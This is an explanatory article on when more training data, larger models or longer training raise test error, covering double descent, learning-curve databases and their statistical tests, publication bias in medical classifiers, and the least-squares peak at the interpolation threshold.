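# When more data, larger models or longer training make machine learning worse

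## What "more is better" means in machine learning

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. Engineers train a spam filter on emails labeled as spam or not spam, and a translation system on sentences paired with their translations. They usually improve such a system by giving it more examples, using a larger model (one with more adjustable numbers), or training it longer. Each of these methods has made systems worse in documented cases, even when the data were sound and the code was correct.

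In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes to translate German into English, first with 4,000 training samples and then with 18,000. They measured each network's error in predicting the words of correct translations that were not in its training data. The larger dataset generally gave lower error, but for some network sizes it gave higher error, even though the network design and training procedure were the same.

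### The basic terms, with one example

Suppose a mortgage lender wants to estimate what a flat would sell for. Its training set is a collection of records of past sales, each listing the flat's floor area, age, storey and price. A learner is a procedure that takes a training set and returns a model, which here is a formula that predicts a flat's price from its other recorded features. Least squares is a learner that chooses the formula's coefficients to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded prices. The distinction between learner and model matters because the same learner can return different models from different training sets.

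A loss is a number that measures how wrong one prediction is. For prices, it is usually the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Test error, also called risk, is the average loss on new cases from the distribution the model is intended for, which here means the flats the lender will value next year. Training error is the average loss on the sales used to train the model. It is a poor guide to test error, since a model that merely memorized those sales would have a training error of zero. The lender can never compute the test error exactly, but it can estimate it from sales it kept out of training.

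Training often minimises something other than the loss used to judge the model. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) gives the standard reason, which is that a count of wrong answers is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a more tractable surrogate loss instead.

Capacity is how complicated a pattern a model can fit. People often approximate it by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. A formula that predicts a flat's price by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another has two parameters. A formula that also uses age, storey, postcode and all their combinations has hundreds. With enough parameters, the formula can reproduce every recorded price exactly, including that of a flat sold cheaply to a relative. The point at which a model is just able to do this is called the interpolation threshold.

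Many learners adjust their coefficients in small steps, each lowering the training loss a little. Training time is measured in these steps or in passes over the training set (epochs). Longer training lets the model fit the training set more closely, so it acts somewhat like extra capacity. Regularisation has the opposite effect. It is any constraint on training that favours simpler or smaller solutions, such as penalising large coefficients or stopping early.

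Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. For example, the lender might fit its formula to city flats and then use it to value farmhouses, or interest rates might double and the same flat sell for less. Either way, the formula's test error goes up even though the formula hasn't changed.

### The expected learning curve

A learning curve plots test error against the size of the training set. Write $P$ for the distribution of cases, $S_N$ for a training set of $N$ cases drawn at random from it, $A$ for the learner and $\ell$ for the loss. The risk of a model $h$ and the expected learning curve of the learner are then

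$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(y,h(x))\big],\qquad \bar R_N(A)=\mathbb{E}_{S_N\sim P^N}\big[R(A(S_N))\big].$$

A learner is monotone if its average test error never rises as the number of sales it is trained on, $N$, grows. To find this average for a given $N$, we train a model on each of many random samples of $N$ sales and average the models' test errors.

The averaging matters because an extra data point can increase the error even when it lowers the expected error. Suppose the lender wants only the average price in one large building, and estimates it by the mean of $N$ sales that are normally distributed around the true value with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2/N$, which falls with every sale, but an unusual sale can still move the estimate further from the truth. This happens about 35 per cent of the time when going from one sale to two, and about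 48 per cent of the time when going from 100 to 101. So a lender that adds one sale and sees the error rise has almost no evidence that its learner is at fault.

Luck cannot explain a rise in the average itself. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) retells a very small example from Grünwald and Kotłowski. A learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that a fair coin lands heads, starting from the assumption that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next flip.

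Before any flip the model gives heads a probability of ½, which is perfect, and the expected loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. After one flip it gives ⅔ to whichever side came up, and the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\ln\tfrac32+\tfrac12\ln 3\approx 0.752.$$

The first flip raises the loss by the same amount whether it lands heads or tails. The expected loss is 0.765 after two flips, 0.764 after three and 0.759 after four, and with enough flips it returns to 0.693. The example is contrived, because the starting guess was exactly right, but it shows that an expected learning curve can go up.

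"Learning curve" is also commonly used to mean the error over the course of a single training run, which Viering and Loog (2023), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call a training curve. Confusing the two meanings causes mistakes. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), models reached a given accuracy on held-out examples in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size, and beyond that size they needed more updates on average as the dataset grew. A team that fixes the number of updates in advance could easily mistake this slowdown for a higher final error.

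### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The classical account of why a larger model can be worse starts from a piece of algebra for squared loss. Suppose prices follow $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true pattern and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of everything else. Let $\hat f_S$ be the model that comes out of training set $S$, and $\bar f$ the average of such models over all training sets of that size. The error on a new case splits into

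$$y-\hat f_S(x)=\varepsilon+\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)+\big(\bar f(x)-\hat f_S(x)\big).$$

Square this and average over noise, new cases and training sets. The cross terms vanish, because $\varepsilon$ averages to zero whatever the rest does, and $\bar f(x)-\hat f_S(x)$ averages to zero over training sets. What remains is

$$\text{expected test error}=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat f_S-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

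The lender's two-parameter formula changes little when fitted to a different file of sales, so its variance is low. It also misprices penthouses every time, which is bias. With 200 parameters and 250 sales, the formula has less bias, but its coefficients vary widely depending on which sales are in the file. As capacity grows, test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve, first falling with the bias and later rising with the variance. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting advice, which is to look for the bottom of the U and distrust any model with zero training error.

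They also showed that the U-shaped curve is often only the left-hand part of a longer one. Past the interpolation threshold, the error can fall again, a pattern they named double descent. The bias-variance decomposition still holds there because it is algebra, but the assumption that variance keeps growing with the number of parameters fails.

### How widely people expect data to help

In the classical account, extra data has an obvious role. At a fixed capacity, more sales steady the coefficients, and variance falls. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives the usual empirical form, which he says holds in the overwhelming majority of problems:

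$$\text{test error}\approx E_\infty+\frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

$E_\infty$ is the error that no amount of data removes, and $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. With $\alpha=0.5$, halving the rest of the error takes four times as much data. With $\alpha=0.34$, an estimate that Novikov quotes from work on scaling up neural networks, it takes nearly eight times as much. The curve therefore flattens quickly, even though more data always reduces the error.

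Novikov's own model suggests why people naturally expect more to be better. In it, learning means mastering individual situations, which the learner can then handle. He proves that if the learner never forgets, its performance cannot decline. But he acknowledges that his model leaves out generalisation, which is the purpose of the lender's formula. The formula uses one set of coefficients for every flat, so a new sale in one street changes the valuations in all the others. Loog and Viering mention a learner that does master cases individually, by repeating the majority label for inputs it has already seen. It is provably monotone but useless on new inputs.

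In the same survey, Loog and Viering cite eight works that state or assume this expectation. In one of them, the textbook *Pattern Classification*, Duda, Hart and Stork claim that error falls steadily with more data on many real-world problems. A reviewer summarizing one of Loog and Viering's earlier papers called the expectation folk wisdom. Eight works are too few to establish how common it is, and Loog and Viering admit that their impression of the field is partly anecdotal. Others share that impression, including Nakkiran and colleagues, who describe the value of more data as the one point on which classical statisticians and deep learning practitioners agree. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) call the expectation a dogma and prove that correctly labelled extra examples can degrade otherwise optimal learners if someone chooses those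 examples after looking at the data.

The expectation that more data helps has been proved in some settings. In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) proved it for the standard way of fitting a normal distribution with unknown variance, when the data really are normal. Even this elementary case had been open until then, which shows how little of the expectation rests on proof. The expectation has more support in practice. Loog and Viering report that peaking (a temporary rise in error as data are added) did not seem to occur very often in a database of learning curves for 246 datasets and 20 classifiers. They add that nobody yet knew how much such declines in performance matter in real applications.

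Their survey covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer, and it assumes that all cases come independently from one fixed distribution. The lender's problem fits that assumption only while the housing market doesn't change. The survey leaves out learners that face an opponent, see only part of their surroundings or share them with other learners. Loog and Viering expect stranger failures in those settings, which is a reasonable guess. The survey's curves also show the effect of adding examples, so it covers model size and training time only briefly.

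Some of the evidence on training time is thin. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that scored models on how closely their internal activity matched biological neural responses. A model trained for 80,000 steps beat another trained for 520,000. But the comparison covers only ten checkpoints (saved states of a model), and the best of them had trained for 1.14 million steps, so it doesn't establish that shorter training is generally better.

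The table sorts the known kinds of decline by what someone increases.

| What increases | Shape of the error curve | Cause | Does the error recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples, near the number that the model can just fit | Falls, climbs to a peak, falls again (peaking) | Unstable fit at the interpolation threshold | Yes, with still more data |
| Training examples, where no available model matches the true pattern | Falls to a minimum, then rises (dipping) | Training on a surrogate loss | No, even with unlimited data |
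| Training examples, in other constructed cases | Rises at small or large training sets | Varies; for the fair coin, a starting guess that was already right | Usually, though Loog and Viering report one curve that goes up and down for ever |
| Examples from another source, or examples that someone selected | Can rise on the cases that matter | Added cases that do not represent the intended ones | Not reliably, with more of the same |
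| Parameters | U-shape, or a fall, a rise and a second fall (double descent) | Variance, which is highest near the interpolation threshold | Often, well past the threshold |
| Training time | U-shape or double descent | Ever closer fit to noise in the training set | In some large networks; mid-sized ones do better to stop early |
| Size or compute of a language model | Rises on particular tasks (inverse scaling) | Differs from task to task | On some tasks |
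| Time in use, or rounds of retraining | Climbs as the world moves away from the training data | Distribution shift | Only with data that match present conditions |

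## Checking whether more data is making a model worse

A single retrained model can get worse by chance, so the lender needs to estimate the whole expected learning curve and test whether a rise in it is real. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) develops such a test and applies it to thousands of learning curves. A team can apply the same test to data it already has.

### The procedure

Suppose the lender has 10,000 past sales and counts a valuation as an error if it misses the sale price by more than 10 per cent.

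1. Choose the training set sizes. Space them by a constant ratio, since error usually changes fastest when data are few. Twenty sizes from 50 to 8,100 sales, each about 31 per cent larger than the last, would do. A coarse grid can step right over a peak.
2. Split the sales at random. Set aside a tenth as test data for a final check, and a tenth of the remainder as validation data. This leaves 8,100 sales for training. Train one model at each size and score them all on the same validation sales.
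3. Repeat the whole exercise with fresh splits. Yan and colleagues used 25.
4. Average the 25 validation errors at each size.
5. Compare every size with every larger size, and find the pair with the largest rise.
6. Test whether that rise is larger than luck would produce.

Write $\hat C(n)$ for the average error at training set size $n$. The rise in step 5 is what Yan and colleagues call the monotonicity violation error:

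$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{mono}}=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i<j}\big[\hat C(n_j)-\hat C(n_i)\big]\Big).$$

The measure is zero if the average error never goes up. Comparing only neighbouring sizes would miss slow rises in error. If the error rises by 0.2 percentage points at each of ten steps, the total rise is 2 points, but no two neighbours differ by more than 0.2. A finer grid of sizes makes this worse because it splits the same rise into smaller steps.

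Step 6 uses a paired one-sided t-test. For each split, subtract the error at the smaller size from the error at the larger size. With $\bar d$ for the mean of the 25 differences and $s_d$ for their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{25}}.$$

Pairing helps because a split whose validation sales are unusually hard to predict raises both errors, and subtracting one error from the other removes most of that effect. The test is one-sided because only a rise in error matters.

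The usual threshold of 0.05 would be too lenient here, because the lender chose the pair with the largest rise out of many. Twenty sizes make $20\times19/2=190$ pairs. If the true curve were flat, nine or ten of them on average would pass a test at the 0.05 level by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives $0.05/190\approx0.00026$.

Suppose the average error rises from 18.0 per cent at one size to 18.8 per cent at a larger one, and the 25 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then $t=0.8/0.3\approx2.7$. A value of 1.7 would be enough for a single comparison planned in advance, but the lender has searched through 190 pairs and needs about 4.0. For $t$ to reach 4.0 with the same spread, the error would have to rise by 1.2 points.

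So the test is strict, and a curve that passes as monotone may still contain a real rise. The test can also err the other way. All 25 splits reuse the same 10,000 sales, so they are not independent, and with enough splits even a trivial rise would become significant. The lender should look at the size of the rise as well as its significance. If it can spare the data, it should also compare the two suspect training-set sizes again on sales that played no part in the search, which needs no correction because it is a single planned comparison.

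The way the data is prepared can also distort the curve. If the lender fills in missing ages with the average age over all 10,000 sales, the model it trains on 50 sales has already used information from the other 9,950. When Yan and colleagues allowed this kind of leakage on their curated datasets, filling in missing values significantly changed only 1.2 per cent of curves, but filling them in and also rescaling the features to a common range changed 12.3 per cent. To measure the effect of adding data, the lender has to compute these averages and ranges from each training set alone.

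Testing 20 training set sizes with 25 splits each requires 500 training runs, which take little compute for a pricing formula but are infeasible for a large language model.

### How often the error rises

LCDB 1.1 is a database of learning curves for 32 learners on 265 tabular classification datasets. Yan and colleagues took their main figures from 72 of these datasets, a public collection whose curators had removed problems that were too easy. Without feature rescaling, 9.9 per cent of the curves were non-monotone, meaning that error rose significantly somewhere on the curve. The test for such rises can wrongly flag at most 5 per cent of curves, and would come near that only if almost all the curves were truly flat. Just 7.1 per cent were roughly flat, so most of the rises are probably real.

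The paper more prominently reports that 14.9 per cent of curves were "ill-behaved", but this figure also includes curves that are not convex. On a convex curve, each extra example helps less than the one before. A curve that stays level and then suddenly improves is therefore not convex, even though it never gets worse. The 9.9 per cent figure is the relevant one for someone worried that more data will do harm.

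Yan and colleagues found peaking in 5.0 per cent of curves and dipping in 6.1 per cent. They counted a curve as dipping if its error was significantly higher at the largest training set than at some smaller one. But in a real dip the error never recovers, however much data is added, and a finite curve cannot show that. Some of these curves may be peaks whose error would have fallen again with more data, and they acknowledge that longer curves could change the count.

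The averages hide very large differences between learners. The table gives percentages of curves in the full database, without feature scaling.

| Learner | How it works | Ill-behaved | Non-monotone | Peaking | Dipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Adds up many small decision trees | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of features, turned into a probability | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
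| Ridge classifier | Least squares with a penalty on large coefficients | 17.0 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | Treats features as independent and normally distributed | 25.3 | 23.0 | 4.5 | 25.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Small neural network | 27.9 | 21.1 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Straight boundary from class averages and a shared spread | 37.7 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 7.2 |
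| Sigmoid support vector machine | Boundary from an S-shaped measure of similarity | 58.5 | 48.3 | 7.9 | 46.4 |
| TabNet | Neural network designed for tables | 74.3 | 17.4 | 42.3 | 4.2 |

Of the 27 learners that enter the overall percentages, three produced more than half of the non-monotone curves on the 72 curated datasets: the sigmoid support vector machine, linear discriminant analysis and quadratic discriminant analysis. The choice of learner is therefore a far better guide to the risk than the 9.9 per cent average. A lender that uses boosted trees is unlikely to see error rise with more data, while one that uses linear discriminants should expect a rise on about a third of datasets. Tree ensembles were among the best learners, but Yan and colleagues saw severe dipping in them on a dataset of endgame positions from the board game dou shou qi, and could not explain it.

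TabNet has the worst total, but mostly because its error drops suddenly at small training sizes. Its row also shows how much the results depend on the strictness of the test. Every peak contains a rise, so peaking should never be more common than non-monotonicity, yet for TabNet it is more than twice as common. Yan and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the Bonferroni correction, which is stricter for some shapes. The 17.4 per cent is therefore probably too low.

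### Whether better preparation removes the problem

Many learning algorithms work poorly when one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100,000. Feature scaling puts features on a similar scale. Min-max scaling maps each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and standardisation gives each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Feature scaling is routine, so it is natural to suspect that the rises in error come from skipping it.

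For most learners, scaling the features makes little difference to how often learning curves are non-monotone. On the curated datasets, 11.2 per cent of curves were non-monotone with min-max scaling and 9.2 per cent with standardisation. The figure without scaling was 9.9 per cent, but it includes four modern learners that the scaled figures leave out. Excluding those four, it was 11.1 per cent, going by the published results for each learner, so min-max scaling made almost no difference overall and standardisation made a small one.

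Scaling did change the results of a few learners a lot. Min-max scaling cut the share of the ridge classifier's curves that were non-monotone on the curated datasets from 18.1 to 1.4 per cent, but standardisation barely helped. For nearest centroid, which assigns each case to the class with the closest average, min-max scaling raised the share from 4.2 to 18.1 per cent. Scaling cannot change the predictions of linear discriminant analysis, because multiplying a feature by ten makes the learner divide that feature's coefficient by ten. The learner's error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of features, because its estimate of the spread shared by the classes is unstable there. About 15 per cent of the curated datasets have fewer than 16 features, and the curves start at 16 examples, so the database misses some of these peaks.

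The multilayer perceptron's peaks were largely a software artefact. They appeared at the same training set sizes on many datasets, which wouldn't be expected of real peaks. The software trains the network on small batches, and the last batch may contain a single example when the training set doesn't divide evenly, as when 401 examples are split into batches of 200. A batch that small can disrupt training, and standardisation made the peaks disappear. A team that finds a spike at one exact size should check the batches before looking for other causes.

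### Why an earlier database looked reassuring

Loog and Viering's impression that peaking was uncommon came from the predecessor of this database, which Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) described in *LCDB 1.0*. They concluded that the large majority of learning curves were largely monotone and convex, without peaks. Mohr and Viering then helped write the paper that called this conclusion premature.

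The older analysis compared only neighbouring training sizes, on a grid four times coarser. It measured how large the violations were but did not test how many were significant. When Yan and colleagues applied their own test to the older curves, they found that 5.1 per cent were non-monotone, barely more than the most that chance could produce. The share in the new database is about twice as high.

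The two results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Even in the newer count, a large majority of curves, 85 per cent, are well behaved. Mohr and colleagues also found that violations became much less likely when they ignored training sets below 64 examples, and less likely again below 256, so a lender with thousands of sales may never enter the range where many of the rises occur. However, the newer count used a conservative correction for multiple comparisons. With Holm's method, which is less conservative, the ill-behaved share rose from 15 to 19 per cent.

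A more serious objection is that both databases used default settings. Most learners have settings chosen before training, such as the strength of regularisation, and a competent team tunes them to the data. The problem is clearest with TabNet, because Yan and colleagues suspect that its defaults suit large datasets, and they ran it without early stopping to keep it consistent with the other learners. They reply that the defaults in scikit-learn, the software library behind most of their learners, are reasonable choices that its community has settled on. This is a fair defence of the results as a warning to people who use the defaults, but the paper leaves open whether the same learners would decline after tuning.

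Tools to answer this question now exist. *LCPP* (Turan and Tax, 2026) provides a free program that computes learning curves with or without tuning. *Building an experimental learning curve database from many configurations* (das Neves Brito, 2025) computed curves for 1,000 settings of gradient boosting, another method that adds up decision trees, on each of ten datasets. It did not test whether any of the curves got worse with more data. Gradient boosting rarely does, even with its default settings, so similar data on linear discriminants would be more informative. The lender can avoid the problem in its own decision by retuning the learner at every training size, using only the training sales of that split.

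### Forecasting from a partial curve

The procedure covers only the training sizes that the lender can form from its own files. To decide whether to buy another 50,000 sales, it has to extrapolate. The common method is to fit a formula to the known part of the curve and read off its value further along. One widely used formula is a power law with an extra constant $d$:

$$\text{test error}\approx E_\infty+\frac{C}{(N+d)^{\alpha}}.$$

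With positive constants, this formula can only fall as data is added, so a team that fits it to the early part of a curve has already assumed that more data will help. Yan and colleagues found that the formula's typical squared error was more than ten times larger on non-monotone curves than on monotone ones, even on the points used for the fit. Two other popular formulas gave similar results.

Forecasting is hard even on ordinary curves. Mohr and colleagues compared 15 formulas with a simple baseline, which predicts that the error will stay at its last known value. Formulas with four constants did best overall. But when the known part of the curve reached 80 per cent of the available training data, the baseline beat all 15, presumably because most curves had flattened by then. The best method also depends on the purpose of the forecast. In das Neves Brito's experiments, a four-constant formula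 predicted the final accuracy of each setting more closely than a random forest, but the random forest was better at identifying the 100 best settings.

The lender can check a forecast before paying for data. It fits the formula to training sets of up to, say, 2,000 sales, predicts the error at 8,100, and compares the prediction with the error it has measured there. If the formula's prediction is no closer than the error at 2,000 sales, or if the procedure has already found that error rises with more data, the forecast is a poor basis for deciding whether to buy more.

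### Choosing a learner on a small sample

Teams often compare learners on a small part of their data to save time. Successive halving, a popular way to do this, trains every candidate on a small sample, drops the worst performers, trains the rest on a larger sample, and repeats until one is left. If the learning curves cross, the first round may drop a learner that would have performed best with all the data.

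Such crossings are common. Mohr and colleagues found that gradient boosting and random forests often started behind other learners and finished ahead of them. The perceptron, a simple linear classifier, rarely overtook another learner after starting behind.

Yan and colleagues ran successive halving on two groups of five learners. Learning curves rarely crossed in the first group but often did in the second. In the first group, the method almost always chose the best or second-best learner. In the second, the May 2025 preprint of *LCDB 1.1* reports that it chose neither in about 80 per cent of cases when the first round used 16 training examples. The gap between the groups was smaller when the first round used 59.

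These failures can happen even when no curve rises, because two steadily falling curves can still cross. A ranking from a small sample may therefore not hold for a large one. A lender that expects to train on 8,000 sales should make its final choice between learners using samples near that size, and should be especially slow to rule out tree ensembles based on smaller samples.

### When only the reported accuracy falls

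Accuracy sometimes appears to fall with more data even though no model has become worse. In *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021) collected the published results of 51 classifiers built to detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment from speech, and found that the studies with more participants reported lower accuracy. They cite the same pattern in a review of more than 200 brain-imaging studies and in another of 55 studies on autism.

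Their explanation begins with the noise in small tests. In a depression study they cite, accuracy estimates ranged from 35 to 95 per cent on test sets of 20 people, and from 51 to 79 per cent on test sets of 100. Chance differences in who was in the test set could explain most of this variation. If a model's true accuracy is 65 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is about 11 points with 20 people and 5 points with 100, so both ranges extend just under three standard errors either way. Researchers are more likely to publish estimates that are too high by chance than ones that are too low. Estimates vary more in small studies, so their published accuracies are further above the truth.

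Reusing data makes the bias worse. Some researchers select features or tune settings on the full dataset and only then split it for testing, so the test cases have already influenced the model. A simulation in Language Log's *When more data makes things worse…* (2022) shows the extreme case, in which a classifier is tested on the same subjects it was trained on. The simulation gives each of 50 to 800 imaginary subjects 50 random features, then uses linear discriminant analysis to sort the subjects into groups. The features carry no information, so no model can do better than chance on new subjects. On the training subjects, however, the classifier appears accurate when there are few of them, and its accuracy falls steadily as their number grows. The post concludes that lower accuracy in larger studies is a reason to collect more data, because the larger studies come closer to the truth.

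That conclusion is probably right, but Berisha and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture. Their plot compares studies with different patients and learners, so it is not a learning curve. Larger studies may also recruit more varied patients, which would make the task harder. A commenter on the Language Log post similarly points out that researchers can exclude difficult cases from small samples.

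The lender could make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose last year's model was right on 19 of 20 test flats, and this year's model, trained on twice as many sales, is right on 80 per cent of 2,000. A model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would get at least 19 out of 20 right about 7 per cent of the time, and more often if someone had tried several versions and kept the best. The lender should score both models on the same 2,000 flats, provided neither model was trained or tuned on them.

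## Why error peaks when data and parameters are equal in number

Like linear discriminant analysis, least squares has a peak in error near the point where training examples and features are equal in number. Its algebra is simple enough to show where the extra error comes from and how to remove it.

### A peak with two coefficients

Suppose the lender's formula has only two coefficients, one for floor area and one for storey. Both features and the price are measured relative to the average flat. The true coefficients are 1 and 0.5. The first flat in the file is one unit above average on both features, so it is worth 1.5 above average, but it sold for 1.6 above average because the buyer was in a hurry.

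Any two coefficients that add up to 1.6 reproduce this price exactly. A common rule is to take the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 0.8 and 0.8, which is a reasonable guess from one sale.

The second flat is almost the same as the first, with 1 unit of floor area and 1.1 of storey. It is worth 1.55 and sold for 1.45. Now only one pair of coefficients reproduces both prices, 3.1 for floor area and −1.5 for storey. The second flat sold for 0.15 less than the first only because of noise, but in an exact fit the whole difference must come from the extra 0.1 units of storey. The squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients has risen from 0.13 to 8.41.

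A third flat has the same floor area, but its storey is one unit below average. It is worth 0.5 and sold for 0.6. No pair of coefficients fits all three prices, so least squares gives a compromise of about 1.05 and 0.45. These are very close to the true values, so adding the third sale has corrected the large error caused by the second.

The problem is general, though these flats are an unusually convenient example. With 1,000 coefficients, it arises whenever one flat is nearly a weighted combination of the others, even if no two flats are alike. Such a combination becomes almost unavoidable as the number of flats approaches 1,000.

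### The minimum-norm solution

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works through the general case. There are $n$ training examples with $d$ features each. The features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Stack the examples as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the prices in a vector $y$, so that

$$y=X\beta+\eta,$$

where $\beta$ holds the $d$ true coefficients and $\eta$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the learner returns $\hat\beta$, its test error is $\sigma^2+\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$. Nothing can remove the $\sigma^2$, so the rest of this derivation is about the excess error $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$.

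Fitting the training data exactly means solving $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns. There are infinitely many solutions if $n<d$ and exactly one if $n=d$. If $n>d$, noise generally rules out an exact solution, and least squares gives the closest fit. In all three cases, the minimum-norm solution is the coefficient vector with the smallest $\|b\|$ among those that minimise $\|Xb-y\|^2$. It is given by $\hat\beta=X^{\dagger}y$, where $X^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when $X$ has no inverse.

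One reason to use this rule is that gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural network training, reaches the same solution if it starts with all coefficients at zero and takes small enough steps, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Each step adds a weighted combination of the training examples to the coefficients, so the coefficients never move in a direction that no example covers.

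### Where the error comes from

Take $n<d$ first. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that the training examples span. Substituting $y=X\beta+\eta$ into the formula gives

$$\hat\beta-\beta=-(I-P)\beta+X^{\dagger}\eta.$$

The learner completely misses $(I-P)\beta$, the part of the true pattern outside the span of the examples. The vector $X^{\dagger}\eta$ is the noise that the learner has fitted as if it were a pattern. These two vectors are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add.

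The examples span a random $n$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. On average, this subspace captures a fraction $n/d$ of the signal $\|\beta\|^2$ and misses the remaining $1-n/d$. Each new example enlarges the span, so the missed signal only shrinks.

The noise part depends on the singular values $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$ of $X$, which measure how strongly the training examples vary along $n$ perpendicular directions. To estimate the coefficient along one of these directions, the learner divides by $\gamma_i$, which also divides the noise by $\gamma_i$. The direction adds $\sigma^2/\gamma_i^2$ to the error, which is large when $\gamma_i$ is small. In the two-flat example, the data hardly varied in the direction that separates storey from floor area.

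Small singular values appear near $n=d$ because each new example lies mostly in the span of the earlier ones. With $d=1{,}000$, an example has a squared length of about 1,000. For the 501st example, about 500 of that lies outside the span of the earlier ones, but for the 991st only about 10 does. The 991st example still adds a new direction, but its component in that direction is small. The smallest singular value is roughly $\sqrt d-\sqrt n$, which is about 9 at $n=500$, 1.6 at $n=900$ and 0.2 at $n=990$.

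Nakkiran estimates how the sum $T_n=\sum_i 1/\gamma_i^2$ grows. Adding an example raises it by about $(1+T_n)/(d-n)$, where $d-n$ is the average squared length of the new part. For large $d$, the solution is $T_n\approx n/(d-n)$. So below the threshold

$$\text{excess error}\approx\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\|\beta\|^2+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}.$$

Above the threshold the examples span the whole space, so the learner misses no signal and only the noise remains:

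$$\text{excess error}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n/d-1}.$$

Hastie and colleagues show that the formula for $n>d$ also holds when features are correlated, so the lender can use it. In the earlier example of high variance, with 200 parameters and 250 sales, the excess error is about four times the noise variance. With 2,000 sales, it would be a ninth of the noise variance.

### The numbers for 1,000 features

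Nakkiran's example has $d=1{,}000$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\|\beta\|=1$. The table splits the excess error into bias and variance, as defined in the first section. The missed signal contributes to bias because part of it is the same for every training set, and to variance because part of it depends on which directions the examples cover.

| Training examples | Squared bias | Variance from the directions covered | Variance from noise | Excess error |
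|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | No finite value | No finite value |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model trained on 990 examples has an excess error of 1.00, five times that of the model trained on 900. A formula that ignores every feature and predicts the average price for each flat would have the same excess error. Bias falls and the variance due to noise rises all the way to the threshold. Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed when they average, so they count all of the missed signal as bias. Their bias formula therefore looks different, but the total is the same.

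Setting the derivative of the excess error to zero gives the size at which more data starts to hurt:

$$n^{*}=d\,\Big(1-\frac{\sigma}{\|\beta\|}\Big).$$

In this example, the error starts to rise at 900 examples and does not return to its value there until about 1,053. Someone who stopped collecting data between those sizes would have had a lower error by stopping at 900. With less noise, the error starts to rise closer to the threshold, and without noise there is no peak. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the error rises from the first example up to the threshold.

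The formulas are approximations for large $d$. For normally distributed features the exact average has $d-n-1$ in place of $d-n$, which raises the error at 990 examples from 1.00 to 1.11 but makes little difference further from the threshold. Nakkiran averaged 50 simulated runs at each size and found close agreement. At $n=1{,}000$ any single run still has a finite error, but a few training sets give such large coefficients that the average does not converge as more runs are added. A curve that averages 25 splits, as in the previous section's procedure, is therefore likely to be erratic near the threshold.

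Error can peak even when the records contain no mistakes. If the price depends on the features in a curved way, a linear formula can't fully capture it, and the part it misses acts much like noise. The lender can find the threshold by counting coefficients rather than fields on the form. A postcode field becomes one yes-or-no column for each postcode, so a dozen fields can easily turn into 1,000 coefficients.

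### Thirty years of earlier work

When Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019, they suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked it. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues replied that the pattern had been published in 1989. Researchers at a French industrial laboratory had trained classifiers on artificial data with the minimum-norm rule, and the classifiers' error fell, rose and fell again as they added examples.

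Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), from the same laboratory, explained the poor results in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* by linking them to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training data's covariance matrix. Those eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values above, apart from a scale factor.

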